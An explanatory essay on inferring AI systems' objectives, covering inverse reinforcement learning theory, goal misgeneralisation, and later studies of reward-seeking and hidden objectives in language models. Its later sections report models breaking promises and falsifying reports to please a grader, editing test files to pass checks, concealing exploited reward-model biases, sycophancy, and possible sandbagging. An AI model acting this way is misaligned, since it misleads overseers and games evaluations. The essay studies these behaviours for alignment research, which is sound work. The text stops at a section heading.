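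P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β measures how consistently the system picks better actions over worse ones. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimality. With only two actions, the probabilities depend on β multiplied by the gap between the two values. If the product is 1, the system takes the better action 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time.

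In the maximum causal entropy model, the system maximises its return plus a bonus for being unpredictable, weighted by a number α. The formula for its choices is the same as in the Boltzmann-rational model, except that the values account for randomness in the system's later choices. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A Boltzmann-rational traveller leans towards the faster route because it values each route as if it will make no mistakes after the first step. A maximum-entropy traveller may prefer the direct train, where a later mistake matters less.

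### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart under each model. If the system is optimal, the observer learns only which actions are best in each state. A system with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for three outcomes makes the same choice as one with utilities of 3, 0 and 2 for the same three outcomes. In every environment except the trivial one with one state and two actions, some reward functions have the same best policies but rank the other policies differently.

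Random mistakes reveal how strong a system's preferences are. A Boltzmann-rational system with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 picks the second outcome more often than the third, and the exact rates reveal the gaps between the utilities. Under both noisy models, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and redistribution, which never change the ranking of policies in that environment. All the remaining candidates are therefore at a STARC distance of zero from the true reward. If a successor makes fewer mistakes, the strength of its preferences is harder to infer, because an evaluator with limited data sees fewer errors.

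This holds only for the environment in which the observer watched the system. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a robot moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to its right, the square diagonally up and to the right, or the square diagonally down and to the right. Moves in other directions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonal squares, with the signs reversed on the left. On average, both give 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a grid where moves never slip, a robot with the first reward function goes right and a robot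 with the second goes left.

Skalse and Abate proved that for every reward function, there are others that fit the same behaviour equally well, and that even a tiny change in the environment is enough to separate them. They used a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, and some of these reward functions are a distance of 1 apart once the environment changes. The same is true if the discount factor changes, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next.

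Watching a system in several environments narrows the set of objectives that could explain its behaviour. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) separated two sources of ambiguity. The first is that shifting and rescaling a reward function never changes the best behaviour, so this ambiguity is permanent but harmless. The second disappears if the observer sees optimal behaviour in a set of environments that covers all possible dynamics. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) showed that combining environments also reduces the ambiguity for maximum-entropy systems.

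Observing the robot vacuum in two flats can show how much it values the far room to within about a tenth. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and cleaning the near room gives it a reward of 1 on the first step. If it goes to the far room in a flat where the reward there comes on the seventh step, it must value that room at 1.88 or more. If it stays near in a flat where the reward comes on the eighth step, it must value the far room at 2.09 or less. A developer can run copies of a model in as many artificial environments as it likes, which nobody can do with a shopper. The method still requires the system to have the same objective in all of them, and the observer to have the right behavioural model.

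### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Behavioural models are never exactly right, and some errors matter far more than others. Skalse and Abate found that the optimality model tolerates no error. But if the observer only wants to know which policies are best, an inaccurate Boltzmann model still gives the right answer as long as the system tries every action occasionally and takes its best actions most often.

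If the observer wants the whole ranking of policies, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β, and only when the true β is the same in every state. Assuming β = 1 for a system whose β is 2 everywhere doubles all the inferred gaps, but doubling a reward function doesn't change the objective. Similarly, the only harmless error under the maximum-entropy model is a wrong value of α.

Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are much more dangerous. Suppose a system can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or take a detour that gives 900 on the first step and −1,000 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.89, the detour is worth 900 − 890 = 10, so the system takes it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 values the detour at 900 − 900 = 0 and concludes that the true reward function predicts the direct route. The observer therefore rejects that function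 and looks for another. Skalse and Abate proved that for all three standard models, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one on their scale.

Small errors in measuring a policy can also lead an evaluator to infer the wrong objective. Consider two Boltzmann-rational systems with β = 1. One values A over B by 0.01, and the other values B over A by 0.01. Their objectives are opposite, but the first picks A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an evaluator would need about 108,000 choices to tell them apart with 95% probability. Every behavioural model in which policies vary smoothly with rewards has this problem. Requiring every reward function to have a certain size doesn't rule out such weak preferences, because potential shaping can bring a reward function to that size without affecting behaviour.

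These are worst cases, and a reward of 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000 would be a strange objective for a system to pursue. An observer with good reason to exclude such rewards can infer more about the objective. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution can no longer produce rival rewards, and if only a single transition carries any reward, shaping can't either. Skalse and Abate caution that the true reward has to satisfy the restriction the observer assumes, and that even then the inference may not be robust.

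Experimental results are also mixed. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved. Joey Hong and colleagues (2023) found settings with continuous actions where tiny errors in the model produced almost unlimited errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured error by subtracting one reward function from the other, which can show a large difference between equivalent objectives. An evaluator can at least repeat the inference with several discount factors and behavioural models, and distrust any conclusion that depends on a particular choice.

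### Any behaviour fits any reward

So far the observer has known roughly how the system turns its objective into actions, but Armstrong and Mindermann considered an observer who doesn't. They described an agent as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. They also assumed that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

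Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every environment cannot rule out any reward function, and watching the agent further wouldn't help. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after a family of theorems showing that no learning method succeeds without assumptions. If an assistant tries to serve the agent's objective, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

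Scientists usually escape from results like this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and described three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

- The planner ignores its input and returns the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner is greedy, taking whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.
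- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.

If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the absurd pairs adds only a few lines of code to a program for the policy, so each is close to the minimum complexity.

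Another, more troubling pair consists of the true planner and the true reward, both negated. Given any reward, the negated planner does what the original would do given the opposite reward, so the two negations cancel and the behaviour is the same. The negations add almost nothing to the length of the program, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish an objective from its exact opposite.

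All these pairs predict the same behaviour for the agent, so someone who only wants to predict that agent can ignore the problem. It matters when the planner changes, as it does when a more capable successor keeps its predecessor's objective. Suppose a robot vacuum faces five flats, each with one dirty room and one clean room, and goes to the dirty room in four of them and the clean room in the fifth. The pairs that explain this behaviour make different predictions about a successor with the same reward and a perfect planner.

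| Planner | Reward | What the perfect successor does |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, with one mistake | For reaching dirt | Goes to the dirty room in all five flats |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything, since it has no preferences |
| Greedy | For each action observed | Repeats all five choices, mistake included |
| Takes the worst action | Against each action observed | Reverses all five choices |
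| Competent planner, negated | Against reaching dirt | Goes to the clean room in all five flats |

### Testing the premises

The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair of planner and reward has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or negating both, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement, although deciding how short is short enough still relies on intuition. They also considered measures of complexity that count running time, but these don't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs but still allows mixtures of them.

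They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They have not proved this, and their evidence is about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a human planner would have to include many details like this. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which people from different cultures judge differently.

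This evidence doesn't carry over directly to AI. For a chess program made of a search routine and a scoring rule, the true pair may be as short as any other. But anyone could build the absurd pairs from the same program with a few extra lines, so the true pair would only tie with them. The negated pair is at most a few characters longer in any case. Simplicity is therefore not enough to identify the true pair, even if the conjecture is false.

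An observer can narrow down the possible objectives by making more assumptions. People often agree about each other's aims, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. For an AI system, one could assume that the planner is mostly competent. This excludes the planner that ignores its reward, the one that takes the worst action and the negated one. It does not exclude the greedy planner, because the observed behaviour is optimal if the reward is for behaving that way. To exclude the greedy planner and its reward, the observer must also assume that the reward depends on outcomes and not on the system's own acts. Answering Bales's charge that any behaviour maximises some utility function requires the same kind of restriction.

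Another reply is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If she wants the money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates that chance from his manner and calls if it is below a half. Reading the program would show which motive she has, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. The parameters of a neural network have no names, so a developer faces a harder task.

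Developers know how they trained the system, which gives them reasons to favour some objectives over others that a general rule about simplicity could not provide. For the vacuums trained in flats with green doors, the obvious candidates are dirt and green doors, and a test in a single flat with white doors can show which one they pursue. But training history doesn't exclude the negated pair, because training rewards behaviour and the negated pair behaves in exactly the same way. To reject it, developers still have to assume that planners generally work towards their objectives rather than away from them.

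Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, replace some of these assumptions with data. They train a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples from tasks whose rewards they already know. The method doesn't need a theory of how the demonstrator plans. It could even learn from gestures or consistently bad demonstrations, as long as these vary with the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the method does as well as the evidence allows. It also came close to the highest possible score on an earlier benchmark of flawed demonstrations.

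The guarantee requires the relation between rewards and behaviour to be the same in use as it was in training. A network calibrated on a predecessor may infer the wrong rewards for a successor that plans differently, so evaluators would need new examples with known rewards for each version.

### Mistaking competence for a change of objective

If an evaluator applies the same imperfect behavioural model to two versions of a system, and both versions plan in the same way, the model's errors partly cancel. Versions with the same objective will then behave the same way, and the evaluator will draw the same conclusion about both, right or wrong. Any difference in the inferred rewards therefore comes from a real difference in objectives, though the evaluator may misjudge its size and may miss other real differences entirely.

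Successors usually plan better than their predecessors, and then the errors no longer cancel. Suppose a predecessor and its successor face the same two choices, and both value the better option in each choice 1 unit more than the worse one. The predecessor has β = 1 on both choices, so it takes the better option 73% of the time. The successor also has β = 1 on the second choice, but it is more consistent on the first, perhaps because its training included more problems of that kind. Its β there is 2, so it takes the better option 88% of the time.

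| | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| True gap, first choice | 1 | 1 |
| True gap, second choice | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the better option, first choice | 73% | 88% |
| Picks the better option, second choice | 73% | 73% |
| Gap inferred with β = 1, first choice | 1 | 2 |
| Gap inferred with β = 1, second choice | 1 | 1 |

The evaluator concludes that the successor's preference is now twice as strong on the first choice as on the second. No rescaling turns gaps of 2 and 1 into gaps of 1 and 1, so the objective appears to have changed. If the successor could get its preferred outcome on only one of the two choices, the evaluator would wrongly expect it to pick the first, when it is actually indifferent. If β had doubled on both choices, the inferred gaps would have been 2 and 2, and the evaluator would have correctly seen no change. This matches Skalse and Abate's finding that, for the Boltzmann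 model, a wrong β is harmless only if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere.

A real change of objective can also go unnoticed. If the successor's true gap on the first choice fell to 0.5 while its β rose to 2, it would still take the better option 73% of the time, and its behaviour would be identical to its predecessor's. More data of the same kind cannot help in either case, because the choice rates depend only on the product of β and the gap.

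Better foresight, like better consistency, can be mistaken for a change in objective. Of the two vacuums that valued the far room at 3, only the one with the higher discount factor went there. If that vacuum were the successor of the other, an evaluator who assumed that both had the same discount factor would conclude that the successor valued the far room more, when it only discounted future rewards less.

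To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs a measure of competence that doesn't depend on the unknown objective. One option is to give both models problems that resemble the original ones, tell them which outcome to aim for, and record how often they succeed. If the successor improves as much on these problems as it did on the original ones, greater competence is the more likely explanation. This test applies the idea of using known rewards on a small scale, and it assumes that a model works as carefully towards an assigned goal as towards one it already has. A model that deliberately underperformed on the assigned problems would invalidate the test. The same confusion can arise in later experiments that apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models.

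### Whether there is an objective to infer

Every method described so far returns a reward function, even for a system that acts at random. An evaluator therefore also needs to know how well any objective explains the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does.

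The calculation starts with a candidate utility function U. For each level of competence, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level of expected utility. In step-by-step environments these are the maximum-entropy policies, one for each value of β. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best of them, compared with guessing:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(d) − log(1/n))]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, where d is the action the system takes, π_β(d) is the probability the policy assigns to that action, and n is the number of actions available.

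In the main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best policy in the set also gives that move a probability of 80%, for an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't affect the score, because the best β halves.

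On this measure, the true utilities in the two-choice example score 0.22 for the predecessor and 0.40 for the successor, which correctly suggests that the successor pursues the same objective more consistently. But the mistaken utilities, with gaps of 2 and 1, score 0.44 for the successor. An evaluator who looked only for the best fit would therefore still choose the wrong objective, while one who tested the old objective on the new behaviour would find that it achieves over 90% of the highest score any utility function could.

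If the evaluator has no candidate utility function, they can search a whole class of them for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, and gave the agent the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of purpose, but the score from the search stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true reward did.

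The result depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator considers. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any system that never varies its response to a situation gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the greedy planner fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. A system may also score low because the evaluator didn't think to include its goal. A means can also look like an end, because a system that can reach its goal only by way of some intermediate outcome scores at least as high for that outcome as for the goal.

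The most serious limitation for comparing versions is that β can be negative. A system that does everything it can to avoid the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it. A successor whose objective had reversed would therefore appear as goal-directed as its predecessor, and towards the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, but they left this correction out of their own measure, so an evaluator comparing objectives has to add it.

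Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores. If they differ only in their first move, for example, that move may take them to different parts of the environment, one of which offers more chance to show a purpose. The calculation requires running many policies in the environment, which may take too much compute for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues have tried it only on small grids.

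## Experiments that try to identify a trained model's objective

Researchers can check an inference about a system's objective if they trained the system themselves and know what they rewarded. The check is imperfect because the system may have learned a different objective from the one they rewarded, like the vacuum that headed for green doors. The best-known real example of this comes from a video game.

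### Two objectives that fit the same training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something its trainers did not intend.

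The agent's success rate alone could have hidden the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a program that moved and jumped to the right at random, which got it in 55.50%.

Going right is also only one of the objectives that fit the agent's behaviour. The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of each level, so Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests that its objective was to go right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which suggests an objective of reaching the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

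Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment but trained the agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

Langosco and colleagues also rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the way it learns.

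### Inferring a reward from a language model's text

A coin is easy to move, but it is less obvious what to change when the system is a language model. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the reward directly from the text that two small models produced, one with 70 million parameters and the other with 410 million. They trained both with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a network called a reward model stands in for human raters. Their reward model was a toxicity classifier that gave higher scores to less toxic text.

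They then applied a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) called the max-margin method. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic completion o⁺ from the trained model with a toxic completion o⁻ from the model before RLHF. They turned each completion into features, using the list of numbers h(o) with which the original network represents the text internally. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of those features:

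R̂(o) = w · h(o) + b

The method adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, to put a wide margin between the scores of the two completions. If x is the score of the clean completion o⁺ minus the score of the toxic completion o⁻, the loss to minimise is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative. Scoring the clean text 3 points higher gives a loss of −3, and scoring it 3 points lower gives a loss of 6. The penalty for scoring the toxic text higher is therefore twice the reward for scoring the clean text higher by the same margin.

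The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text in held-out test sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50% when the RLHF training had gone badly, so the method's results depended on what the model had learned.

These figures are weaker evidence about the models' objectives than they appear. The researchers had already sorted the pairs by toxicity, so the method only had to find toxicity among the features. It would probably have missed an objective that nobody had thought to sort by. The inferred rewards also matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the original reward model did, so they disagreed with it about some sentences. Accuracy on the labels therefore does not measure how closely the method recovered the reward used in training.

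A more direct test is to train a new model on the inferred reward. For the smaller model, this lowered the probability of toxic output from 12.38% to 6.15%, close to the 6.71% reached with the original reward. For the larger model, RLHF with either reward lowered the probability only slightly, from 23.65% to about 22%.

The ambiguity theorems predict that many reward functions will fit the same behaviour, and Joselowitz and colleagues found this in practice. They made 60 passes over the data in fitting a reward function, and each pass produced a different version. For the smaller model, eight versions performed similarly well but assigned quite different scores. Some gave large rewards for clean text, and others gave large penalties for toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, because the different functions might represent different people's preferences. But the functions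 came from one fitting run on one model, so no evidence links their differences to differences between people. Some of the variation may also be harmless, since adding a constant to every score can turn a reward for clean text into a penalty for toxic text. Comparing the functions with a distance that ignores such changes could have shown how much they really disagreed.

Members of the same group later replaced the single estimate with a probability distribution over rewards. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) started with a broad distribution over the reward's weights and updated it on five batches of paired completions, each of which narrowed it. They then trained models on the average reward from each stage. After one batch, the reward was still so uncertain that the model learned to exploit it, avoiding toxic words by producing repetitive fragments. From the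 second batch onwards, training on the average reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

An evaluator can also use the distribution to spot text unlike anything in the data, because the plausible rewards then disagree about it. But the distribution covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. If it is narrow, the data have determined the weights, but the true objective may not be a weighted sum of those features. In one comparison, updating in batches produced a far narrower distribution than a single round did, with about the same accuracy. The method also did less well on helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. It predicted about 73% of helpfulness preferences, and a model eight times larger did hardly any better.

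*IR³* (2026) combines IRL with interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. It reconstructs the reward a model has learned, then searches the reconstruction for features associated with reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring).

### Weighing honesty against kindness

All of these methods look for a single reward, but a model may balance several aims, and its successor may weigh the same aims differently. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated such weights with a mathematical model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech.

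In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model learns the speaker's true opinion, from one star to five, and picks the likeliest reply from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The cognitive model treats the speaker as Boltzmann-rational, with this total utility for each reply:

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

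Informational utility, U_inf, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating. Social utility, U_soc, is the rating the listener will expect after hearing the reply. Presentational utility, U_pre, reflects how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project.

Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives that rating a probability of 80% and expects 1.2 stars. For "not amazing", the figures are 20% and 2.5 stars. Leaving presentation aside, a speaker with weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness gets a utility of 0.20 from "terrible" and −0.38 from "not amazing", so the speaker prefers "terrible". With the weights reversed, the utilities are 0.77 and 1.27, so the speaker prefers "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights from the language models' replies.

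Murthy and colleagues tested the method by telling commercial models which aim to prioritise. Telling the models to be informative raised the estimated weight on information, as it should. Telling them to make the listener feel good mainly raised the presentational weight, so the models appeared kind without putting much weight on kindness itself. They had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth.

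They then tracked the weights during training. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods, for eight combinations. One dataset, UltraFeedback, emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and the other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. As the researchers expected, UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and HH-RLHF generally led to a higher one on kindness.

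Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, so an evaluator who compared only the later checkpoints would have missed it. The starting model also had a lasting influence. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and the difference persisted after both were trained on the same data. The exception was the balance that the models tried to project, which ended up at about the same value in all four combinations under one of the two training methods.

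This suggests that a fine-tuned model may keep much of its starting model's balance of values, and that two models trained on the same preference data can still differ. But each preference-training run made only one pass through the data, and longer training might erase more of that original balance. The cognitive model also assumes that the aims that explain human politeness are the right ones for describing a language model.

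### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model whose objective is to do what its developers intend behaves like one whose objective is a high score from its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two objectives, as moving the coin does in CoinRun, by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and measuring how much its behaviour changes. The paper defines reward-seeking as this dependence of behaviour on beliefs about the grader. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

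Simply telling the model what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve the claim or realise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and manuals that treat a claim as true. The documents described what various parties wanted but not how AI models behave, so that the model could not just copy the behaviour.

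An early version of the test, which instilled one preference at a time, could not identify which party a model was trying to please. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents stating that European Union law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents mentioned.

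The final version forces a choice. The researchers train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants a feature f and another party wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap as

rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

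A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The features were three matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. To test every pair of parties in both directions, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 coding tasks.

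On average, the gap in the grader's favour over every other party grew between the early and late checkpoints. The researchers estimated a probability of more than 99.9% that each increase was real. Gaps between the other parties stayed small. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results elsewhere were mixed. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

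They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain tool, then turns out to need that tool to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and the leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of broken to kept promises. Højmark and colleagues use this measure for coding style because differences in percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%.

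| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty in the other condition depended on believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

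### Whether the change was in the objective

The late checkpoint might have been better at using what it had learned from the documents without its objective giving the grader any more weight, in which case a gain in competence would be mistaken for a change of objective. Both checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but the late one mentioned them more often while working on tasks. Among the samples with the longest reasoning on the ten ethical-conflict tasks that the researchers had added to their original four, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% to 11%.

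The small gaps between the other parties do not fully resolve this objection. If the early checkpoint already slightly favoured the grader but had no preference between users and the leadership, better recall would increase only the preference for the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran a stronger check by counting only the samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each of the three pairings with the grader. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on any of the added tasks, so the comparison relies on few early samples. The increase also appeared among samples of similar length, so longer reasoning did not explain it. A real change in the objective is the more likely explanation, though its size is uncertain.

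All of this evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5, which suggests something similar happens elsewhere, although a model can notice a grader without siding with it. The test compares only the parties that the researchers chose, so an influence they left out could be stronger than any they included. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and with a new model a gap of zero might only mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences. Nobody yet knows whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align, which is one of the questions in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*.

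### Testing the methods on planted objectives

Højmark and colleagues checked their test on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to the training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its new objective least well.

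They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that checked their work. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

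In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a model's objective without being told what it was. They trained a language model on documents about supposed biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that were described in the documents but that it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the rewarded behaviours.

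Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, eliciting revealing behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. One game with one model can't give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that access to the model's parameters and training data matters a great deal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a replica of the model for testing other methods, and report that techniques from the game informed later audits of production models.

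### From planted objectives to unplanted ones

Models with planted objectives are most useful for ruling methods out. Højmark and colleagues abandoned their original test because it failed on models whose objectives they knew, and without those models they might have trusted it. Success on such models is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a method can find one kind of objective, instilled in one way, when it is present.

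An objective that emerges during ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they planted theirs with a fairly small amount of data, which probably created surface patterns rather than deep preferences. The Redwood models are a better test in this respect, because their reward-seeking came from reinforcement learning and nobody had written it into the examples. Planting an objective can also leave clues in the training data. In the audit, the teams that searched this data could find documents about the biases the model was exploiting. The CoinRun agent's training data had no such descriptions, because the agent learned to go right by playing thousands of levels in which that happened to work.

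Experiments with planted objectives also provide little evidence about false alarms. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 33 points, but nobody knows its true objective, so the gap could be a false alarm or evidence of a real objective. Comparing versions cancels only the errors that affect both equally, so it doesn't help if the method works on the predecessor but not on the successor. An evaluator could check for this by planting the same objective in copies of both versions. If the method found it only in the predecessor's copy, a reassuring result for the successor would be very weak evidence.

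## Experiments that try to detect a known change

Detecting that a model has changed is easier than recovering its objective. Researchers can find the smallest change a test can detect by deliberately changing a model in steps of known size. They can also measure how often the test detects a change when there was none, which experiments with planted objectives rarely show.

### Emergent misalignment

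Most of these experiments rely on emergent misalignment, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues reported and named in 2025. When they fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, it also became misaligned on unrelated questions, asserting that AI should enslave humanity, for example. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) then released smaller datasets that produce the same kind of effect, including datasets of subtly harmful medical advice and risky financial advice.

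The effect is often small. When Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Replies to the same question are not independent, and one of Betley and colleagues' evaluations had only eight questions.

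### Kaplan's instrument

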